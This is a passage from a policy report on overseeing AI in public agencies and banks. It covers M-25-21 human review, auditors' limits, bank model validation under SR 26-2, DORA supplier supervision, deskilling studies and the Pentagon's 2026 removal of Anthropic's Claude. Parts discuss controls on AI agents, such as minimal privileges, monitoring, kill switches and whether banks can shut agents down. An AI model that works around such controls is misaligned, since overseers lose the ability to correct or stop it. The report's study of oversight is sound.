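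Rojas's point about capacity and Phogat's about responsibility may both be right, since an agency can lack the people to review what its AI does and still have to answer for it. M-25-21 does not settle the disagreement, because it requires "suitable" human oversight of high-impact AI but does not require a person to approve every decision.

Rojas wanted to give AI agents minimal privileges and let them run without a person only where the agency had good risk management, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone to protect those networks. Continuous monitoring would replace some of the work reviewers do now.

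These are sensible controls for IT security. An agent that has no permission to delete a database can't delete it, however badly it reasons. The controls are much less useful when an agent makes decisions about people. If the department let an agent refuse farm loans, the agent could refuse the wrong farmers all year without exceeding its privileges or causing any unusual network traffic.

To replace case-by-case review of those loans, the department would have to test the agent on past applications, have staff decide a random sample of new ones themselves, and hear appeals. It could also delay each refusal for a few days so that staff could correct a faulty batch before it took effect. This might work better than having tired reviewers approve everything, given how many errors reviewers miss. But the department would still need staff to check the sample and hear appeals, and more refusals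 would bring more appeals. An agency that has cut too many staff to review individual decisions may not have enough left to do this either.

The department would also need the technical controls that Rojas described. He said the department had a "great" buffer zone, but five months earlier its inspector general had reported that most of the AI uses in the 2024 inventory had no security approval. The department may have fixed this since, but it should be able to prove that before it removes the reviewers.

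### Who checks the checkers

Under M-25-21, agencies do much of the checking themselves. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment works inside the agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. The chief AI officer must promote the use of AI, oversee its risks and decide on waivers. If the agency's leaders judge the officer by how quickly AI spreads, the officer has a reason to grant more waivers.

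Inspectors general and GAO are further removed from these pressures, but they can only recommend changes. In its report on the Defense Department, GAO asks Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on similar AI issues.

Auditors also depend on agencies for information. GAO has a legal right to agency records, but it may have to go to court if an agency withholds them. Auditors will know when an agency refuses, but they may not notice a gap in its inventory. The IRS listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Even the full list left out AI tools that support criminal investigations, according to *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management* (Collins, 2026). Brookings' government-wide count omits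 any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. An auditor who samples only from an agency's own list could be misled, as Australia's Ombudsman was when it cleared Robodebt partly because officials gave a false account of it.

Overseers have begun to use AI themselves. The Brookings study searched more than 165,000 federal job advertisements for technical jobs, using a list of keywords that a language model drafted and the researcher then reviewed and changed. If the list missed a term that agencies often use, the count of AI jobs would be too low, and readers could not tell from the total. The study describes the method, so another researcher could repeat it with different keywords.

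An inspector general who used a model to decide which systems to audit should publish at least as much, and choose some systems at random. Otherwise human auditors might never see a kind of failure that the model had not learned to recognise. M-25-21 would not require GAO to do either, because the memorandum's definition of "agency" comes from a statute that excludes GAO.

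## Banks and the independent checking of models

US federal agencies mostly check their own AI. Banks check their own models too, but an outside supervisor then examines how well they did it. Banks used statistics to decide who gets a loan long before most public offices did, and a US supervisor issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. Supervisors took an interest early because a bad model can lose a bank's money, and a failing bank can hurt depositors and other banks. Bank supervision is probably the longest-established oversight regime for institutions that use models to make decisions. It relies on independent validation, in which a model is tested by people who did not build it, do not profit from its use and can stop it from being used.

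### SR 11-7 and its replacement

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the best-known rules, guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the main elements, including validation, monitoring, documentation and checks on suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*.

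The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They promise that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. SR 11-7 was never a binding regulation either, but this explicit promise removes much of the pressure on a bank that would rather not pay for validators.

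SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that reads their bank statements. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), the head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion, saying that applying rules written before generative AI had created uncertainty and held back innovation. A commentator in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that bankers now have to work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI.

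The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework to help its examiners assess "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework creates no new requirements. It advises examiners to focus more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is, so a simple rule-based agent that can make payments may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC (2026)). SR 26-2 is narrower in this respect because its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software, so it would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

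### Effective challenge

Both versions of the guidance rely on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. SR 11-7 based this on incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 sets much the same conditions: independence, expertise, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change.

A validator whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has a reason to approve a lending model. A bank can remove that incentive by paying her from a separate budget, but she will still have to rely on the developers' claims if she can't follow the mathematics. And if she finds a serious flaw, her review will have no effect if the sales director can launch the model anyway. The government lawyers who questioned Robodebt in 2014 were in roughly this last position.

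Validators are usually employees of the bank whose models they test, so they are only partly independent. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the validators' place in the organisation. This is reasonable for a small bank that can't afford a separate department, but an examiner needs much longer to judge rigour than to check reporting lines on an organisation chart.

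### A credit model from registration to retirement

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide who gets a $10,000 personal loan. (All the figures are invented.) The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. A loan that the customer repays earns the bank $600, and a default costs it $6,000. If *p* is the chance of default, the bank breaks even when

600 × (1 − *p*) = 6,000 × *p*

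which gives a *p* of about 9.1%. The bank plans to accept applicants in three bands, with predicted default rates of 2%, 4% and 8%, and to refuse everyone riskier.

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, listing the model's purpose, owner and any other models that use its results. The bank's forecast of its total losses, for example, uses the model's default estimates, so an error in those estimates would carry into the forecast. The developers then document their data, assumptions and method in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the model. Auditors often found this kind of record missing at US agencies.

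The developers train the model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans they set aside from the same years. The model does well. The validator runs a harder test, using 8,000 loans that the bank made in 2024 under its old rules.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2%) | 4,000 | 80 | 84 |
| Medium (4%) | 3,000 | 120 | 135 |
| High (8%) | 1,000 | 80 | 130 |

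The model puts the bands in the right order, so it would pass a test of whether it can rank applicants. But the bank also needs the predicted default rates to be accurate, because it uses them to decide where to stop lending. In the high-risk band, 13% of borrowers defaulted, well above the break-even point. The bank expected to make an average of $72 on each of these loans but would lose $258. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would rarely produce more than about 97 defaults if the predicted rate were correct.

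The validator looks for the cause and finds that half of the high-risk borrowers came through a price-comparison website that the bank joined in 2024. Of those 500 borrowers, 90 defaulted. Of the other 500, 40 defaulted, which matches the predicted 8%. The training data ended before the bank had any customers from the website.

SR 26-2 suggests adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model that performs badly, and a bank can also limit its use. Here the validator refuses to pass the model for website applicants. The bank's model committee approves it for everyone else, and loan officers decide the website applications until the developers have enough data to retrain the model. The sales director might want to launch it for all applicants at once. SR 26-2 does allow a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank takes precautions such as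 limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Such an exception could stay in place for as long as the bank uses the model if no end date is set.

After the launch, the bank compares predicted and actual defaults every month. Defaults can take a year to appear, so it also watches for earlier signs, such as missed first payments or a change in where applicants come from. It agrees in advance to hold a review if defaults in any band are 25% above the prediction. When a better model replaces this one, the bank has to make sure its loss forecast no longer relies on the old scores. It also has to keep the records in case a customer disputes an old refusal.

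None of these steps reveals how many of the people the bank refused would have repaid, just as unappealed insurance denials don't reveal how many were wrong. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise have narrowly refused. If their true risk of default is 10%, the expected loss is $60 a loan, or $12,000 for a sample of 200. That is cheap, but SR 26-2 gives the bank little reason to do it, because the guidance defines model risk as "adverse financial consequences" and a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant most. Applicants have to rely on other laws for protection, including those against discrimination in lending.

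### What supervisors have found

The OCC's risk report of December 2025 found that banks of all sizes were exploring AI and that some were using sophisticated models in credit underwriting, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The OCC also warned that banks might put their long-term performance at risk by investing too little in new technology.

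By June 2026 examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about suppliers, subcontractors and "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. According to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), by October US regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese models and whether they could audit and shut down their AI agents. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, also according to Reuters.

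These reports contain more of the supervisors' questions than of the banks' answers, because examinations are confidential. There seems to be no public count of how many AI models fail validation or how often a validator stops one from being used. Federal agencies, by contrast, publish AI inventories, which Brookings used to count their missing safeguards. The banking regime may work better than the agencies' regime, but outsiders cannot verify much of this.

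The evidence about suppliers is better. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption, and the figures cover every kind of technology, not just AI. Still, a single supplier can disrupt many banks at once. A Google Cloud outage affected several European firms for hours in October 2026, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted a full day. A validator who tests one bank's models cannot see how many other banks rely on the same supplier.

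### Supervising suppliers under DORA

The EU supervises the largest suppliers directly. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, three EU financial regulators can designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*. No company that sells only AI is on the list yet. Officials expect some to be added, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, but have given no date.

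A lead overseer can demand information from a designated company, investigate it and inspect its premises. If the company does not take the measures the overseer requires, the penalty can reach 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months (European Union (2022)). A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year could owe €1 million a day, or about €180 million in all, which is only half a percent of its annual turnover. Most companies would also want to avoid the publicity. Inspections outside the EU are harder. An agreement with British regulators allows them at UK sites only if the supplier consents and the regulators do not object, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*.

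DORA covers whether a service stays secure and available. An AI company could satisfy its overseer and still sell a model that misreads payslips, and the bank remains responsible for finding such errors. DORA requires banks to write audit and termination rights into their contracts, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains. However, a right to terminate is of little use without a replacement, a difficulty the Pentagon has also faced with Anthropic's Claude.

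### Validating a general-purpose model

The validator of the credit model knew its purpose, had its training data and could be sure that the bank would use the same model she tested. She might have none of these advantages with a language model from an outside supplier.

A language model can draft letters, summarise complaints and read bank statements, and nobody can validate it for everything it might do. The OCC's framework suggests defining each use separately, with limits stated "in terms that can be tested", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). A bank may treat any activity outside those limits as a failure of control, even if the output looks reasonable. This approach seems workable for a narrow task, such as extracting monthly income from bank statements. Staff can work out the right answers for 1,000 statements and count how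 many the model gets wrong, perhaps 20. The validator should run the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

Then the supplier updates the model, and the new version gets 45 of the test questions wrong. A bank that has advance notice and the right to keep the old version can decline the update. Otherwise, it may learn of the change only when loans go bad. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require such notice, although a small bank may not have the bargaining power to get it. The bank can also repeat the test every night, which takes little extra work because staff have already worked out the answers.

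Hidden training data is harder to deal with. If the supplier trained its model on the test questions, a high score means little, though a bank can reduce this risk by testing the model on its own private records. The bigger problem is that the validator doesn't know where the model is likely to fail. In the credit example, if she had known the dates of the training data, she would have had reason to worry about website customers before counting any defaults.

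One reply is that none of this matters if the results are good. Banks judged loan officers by how their loans turned out, without inspecting their thinking. SR 26-2 partly supports this view, accepting that for some models it may be more practical to compare results with those of other models than to assess the theory behind them. The argument is convincing for reading bank statements, because there is a right answer and the bank can check it the same day.

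The case for judging a model by its results alone is much weaker in lending. A bank waits a year to learn whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A good record in years of low unemployment is also little evidence of how a model will perform in a recession. Testing can miss rare failures too. If an agent makes 300 test payments without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 1,000 mistakes a month at 100,000 payments a month. Nor does accuracy satisfy every legal duty. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is difficult if nobody can establish why the model rejected an applicant, however accurate it is. Testing results is enough only where they come quickly, cover everyone the model affects and include the failures that would do the most harm.

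### What public agencies lack

A public agency could copy most of this by keeping an inventory of its models, hiring validators and letting them block a launch. It would still have no equivalent of the bank supervisor, who inspects routinely, can see confidential records and can impose penalties, which the auditors of US agencies cannot do.

US bank supervisors are giving up some of this power. Since October 2025 the OCC has promised not to criticise a community bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validates its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). The OCC and FDIC have proposed making formal findings against banks harder to issue, and staff cuts have left all three federal banking agencies with fewer experienced examiners (Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*).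 Supporters say that examinations had become box-ticking and should concentrate on material financial risk. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to reverse the curbs on examiners, arguing that they leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks. Her objection has some force for credit models too, since a supervisor who waits for large losses will respond at least a year late.

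The sanctions would also need to be different. Fining a welfare office takes money from the public it serves, and the office has no licence to revoke. It would be more useful to give an outside body the power to suspend a single system until it passed validation. But a pension office that depends on its AI might be unable to pay anyone during the suspension. Pensioners would have to wait for the office to recover, whereas a bank's customers can usually borrow somewhere else.

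## Loss of staff skill at an accounting firm, in endoscopy and in aviation

A pension office can keep operating while its AI is suspended only if its staff can still calculate pensions by hand. People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, which researchers call skill loss or deskilling. People hired after the software is introduced may never learn the task. Few studies have measured either effect among professionals, but one followed an office that lost a skill and then had to recover it.

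### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is mainly about industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, because the plant is already behaving strangely and the usual actions may not work. But an operator who has spent a year watching a screen has had no practice at controlling the plant.

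An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't easily tell whether the original fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge of how the plant works also fades without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing, which isn't possible in an emergency.

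Watching the system doesn't keep people ready either. Even highly motivated people can't stay alert for a rare event beyond about half an hour. If managers make them keep a log, they can write down the readings without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge reported a concern that supervisors of the first automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which later generations would not have. An institution can therefore automate a task and notice no loss of skill for years. Her remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or, if that was impractical, to have them practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would intervene least often.

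### The firm that switched its software off

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. Its accountants track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose value falls at one rate in a company's accounts and another for tax.

For example, using invented rates, a client might buy a machine for €100,000 and write off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year, while the tax rules allow €25,000. The accountant must record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If differences build up unrecorded, their source is hard to trace. There is little official guidance, so accountants learn mostly from experience.

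From 2008 AccComp used a specialised program that did nearly all of this work. It calculated the depreciation, received updates when tax law changed, and produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form. The tax office asked fewer questions than before. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations.

In 2015 managers decided to replace the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to return to Excel. The one employee responsible for keeping colleagues up to date on the rules disliked the decision and soon left.

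Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. The old program had always recorded them, and at least one accountant had not known the step existed. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to work out the missing figures. The accountants then relearned the work from old client files, the program's manual and tax law, and the firm made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

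### How reliance and skill loss reinforced each other

The accountants found the work burdensome and were glad to hand it to the program. It was so reliable that they stopped following its calculations, stopped studying the rules and sent its reports to the tax agency without checking them. One of them, Mary, answered the agency's questions by copying the program's suggested replies. As their skills declined, the work would have become even more burdensome to do by hand, which gave them another reason to rely on the program.

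The team also relied too much on the employee who later left, the only one required to attend outside training and pass on what it covered. Another accountant, Amy, often stopped paying attention in the internal sessions because the program already handled the material. Even the team leader trusted the program's reports without question.

The program saved the firm time and caused no visible problems, so managers had no obvious business reason to enforce training or test anyone's skills. The accountants' attitude was understandable. "It worked!" said Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years. But the accountants remained legally responsible for the reports.

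The study is good evidence of how an office can lose a skill without noticing, but not of how often this happens. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. They had no tests of the accountants' skills from before the program arrived, so they relied on people's memories. Skill loss does not explain all of the disruption, because the new system would have slowed down even an expert, but an expert would have known to record the depreciation differences.

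Among the accountants, Sue had known the work well and forgotten it, while Amy and Mary had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points. A refresher course might be enough for Sue, but Amy and Mary needed to learn parts of the job for the first time.

### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial, which switched the AI on or off automatically by date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the days without AI to see whether the doctors' own performance had changed.

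The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that other changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation or a trend over time could still explain the fall.

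The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to spot an adenoma. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing things out. If so, a reminder might help more than retraining. They found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy as before, but these were too rare to provide a sensitive test.

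A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

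| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their results without it were about the same as at the start, once adjusted for differences between patients.

Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors used a different AI system, and a fall in the detection of very small polyps would not have appeared in their results. The trial also had only six experienced doctors, so its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%. Still, the Norwegian trial makes a large and general loss of skill less likely than the Polish result alone suggested.

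### Beginners who learn with AI

The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors reached the final phase about 17 months after the first phase, and might have improved in that time without AI. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it can't show whether AI slowed their learning.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that learning with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. But they assessed only six doctors, so one unusually talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

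Experiments outside medicine have been less encouraging. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. A chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

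Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar result for programmers in January 2026. They gave 52 developers tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. The developers with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they then averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one.

Both experiments measured learning over a short period, so they can't show how a trainee would perform after five years in a job. They do suggest that the order of work matters. A trainee caseworker gets practice and feedback by deciding a claim before seeing the AI's answer, but may get neither if the answer comes first. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI agents may never develop the basic skills needed to supervise those agents.

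Institutions can also lose expertise by not hiring trainees. Rohde argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) that AI output can lead managers to think they need fewer junior staff, so fewer people go through the apprenticeship that produces experts. The paper offers no new data, but the mechanism is plausible. An office that stops recruiting trainees saves money immediately and may not run short of experts for a decade.

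### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines cannot avoid Bainbridge's problem, because autopilots do much of the flying and a crew can't shut down an aircraft in mid-air. In 2009 the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic. The pilots responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on the disaster as evidence that reliance on automation can weaken pilots' skills.

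Regulators require pilots to keep practising. Under US rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the aircraft or an approved simulator. A captain normally takes a flying test every year, with a second test or a simulator session in between, and can't keep flying passengers after failing one. Since 2019, simulator training has also had to cover situations such as flying by hand with unreliable speed readings.

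The evidence on whether pilots keep their skills is mixed. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a bad sign for offices, where most of the work is thinking. AccComp's accountants could still do arithmetic but no longer knew which calculations the job required.

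In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had no adequate way to assess pilots' manual flying skills. Flying is very safe, but partly because of better aircraft and air traffic control, so one can't tell from the accident rate how much the tests help.

When the FAA adopted the newer training requirements in 2013, it estimated that the whole package would cost the industry about $270 million to $350 million and prevent harm worth about $690 million. Office staff could practise much more cheaply, because they can work through old cases instead of using a simulator.

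### Which skills an institution can give up

Losing a skill is often acceptable when a better tool replaces it. Few people can still calculate with logarithm tables, and nobody is worse off for it. If AccComp had kept its program, its accountants might have kept producing correct reports for years, with more time for other work.

In colonoscopy, the benefit of AI could easily outweigh some loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors' unassisted rate falls by six points, and the AI's benefit is measured against their original performance, a centre's overall detection rate still rises as long as it has AI for more than 43% of procedures. In routine use the benefit may be smaller. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*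 reports rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. With that benefit, the centre would need AI for about 73% of procedures, so it would still gain if its AI almost never failed.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts that many tasks and skills become obsolete, but argues that the practice people got from them may still matter. AccComp did not need accountants who could calculate depreciation quickly. But doing the calculations had taught its accountants that the accounts and the tax return could differ, and they needed to know this to check the program's reports.

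An institution therefore has to keep the ability to judge its AI's output for as long as its staff are responsible for the results. It also needs people who can handle the cases that the AI can't, even though they no longer have easier cases to practise on.

The less time people can wait for an institution's services, the better it must be able to run without its AI system. A tax office might safely leave some returns for a month, but an emergency department can't leave its patients for an hour. If an institution can't train new staff to work without the system, it will lose that ability when its present staff leave.

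Not everyone needs all of these skills, but AccComp's case shows that relying on one expert is dangerous, because that person may leave when the firm needs them most.

### A drill with the system off

An office could test these abilities by switching off the AI for one team at a time, on randomly chosen days. It should run the first test before it adopts the AI, or soon afterwards, as a baseline for later results.

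Counting the cases staff complete in a drill without the system would show whether the office could run without it. For example, 40 caseworkers might receive 400 claims a day and once have been able to decide them all by hand, at ten each. If three years later they manage only six each in a drill, or 240 a day, an outage of ten working days would leave 1,600 claims undecided.

Speed is a poor measure of judgment, so experts would also re-decide a sample of the claims. Staff would have to explain how the AI had reached some of its past results and find errors planted in others. When AccComp's head of finance services asked an accountant where certain figures came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report, an answer that should fail the test. The drill should include unusual cases that staff have not rehearsed, since they will not be able to rehearse the next real exception.

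Separate scores for older and newer staff help to distinguish skills that people have lost from those they never learned. The results might look like this:

| Correct decisions without AI | First drill | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who joined before the AI | 90% | 82% |
| Staff who joined after the AI | not yet hired | 65% |

With 200 decisions from the older staff in each drill, the margin of error on the change would be about seven percentage points, so the eight-point fall in their score is probably real. The newer staff may have scored lower because they never learned the work, or because they have less experience. The office could have the older staff teach the newer staff for a month and then retest them. If the newer staff's scores barely changed, the office would have reason to doubt that it could still train successors.

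Drills do more harm when the AI is good and the cases are live. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend that doctors regularly practise without AI. A centre that performs 2,000 colonoscopies a year and switches off its AI for one in 20 would do 100 without it. On the figures above, about two to eight of those 100 patients would have adenomas that doctors missed but would have found with AI. The centre would also learn little about its doctors' skills, because the margin of error on 100 procedures is about nine percentage points. It would have to pool its results with other centres to detect a six-point fall.

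A benefits office can avoid most of this drawback by having staff decide a claim unaided and then showing them the AI's answer before the decision goes out. This tests their judgment and gives them practice, but it does not show how the office would manage if the AI went down.

Drills can also create false confidence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to remedies such as training and procedures, which can worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Staff who know the date of a drill and prepare for it may pass without being ready for a real failure, and managers may then feel safe relying on the AI even more.

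A drill is especially useful before an institution withdraws a system on purpose. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often expect the old skills to return by themselves once the AI has gone. While the old program was still running, AccComp's managers could have asked an accountant to prepare one client's tax report in Excel and compared it with the program's report. They would probably have discovered the missing depreciation differences while the colleague who understood them still worked there.

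## The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic's Claude

AccComp's managers dropped a program to simplify the firm's IT, whereas the US Defense Department dropped Anthropic's Claude in 2026 because of a dispute with the company. The department had to replace the model during a war. The case shows the risk of depending on a supplier. It also raises the question of who may decide what a government uses an AI system for, which rarely comes up with accounting software.

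### From the first contract to the ban

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the language model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it became the first AI model that the military approved for its classified networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Much of what is known about the dispute that followed comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails between the two sides.

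Anthropic's contract terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause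 in every AI contract.

Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about Claude's role in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic had expected the military to call for permission if it needed an exception to the two limits.

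On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave some, including the Defense Department, six months to do so. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

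### What it took to remove Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, which they first had to find. The Pentagon also ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic. The health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" three days after Trump's order. Both departments could have gathered this information before they had a deadline.

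Part of the Pentagon's dependence on Claude came through other companies' products. Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Reuters reported in March that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to switch models and rebuild parts of the software. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so developers have to retest each workflow.

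One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Others delayed switching from Claude because they were still building workflows on it or expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began within days of the ban.

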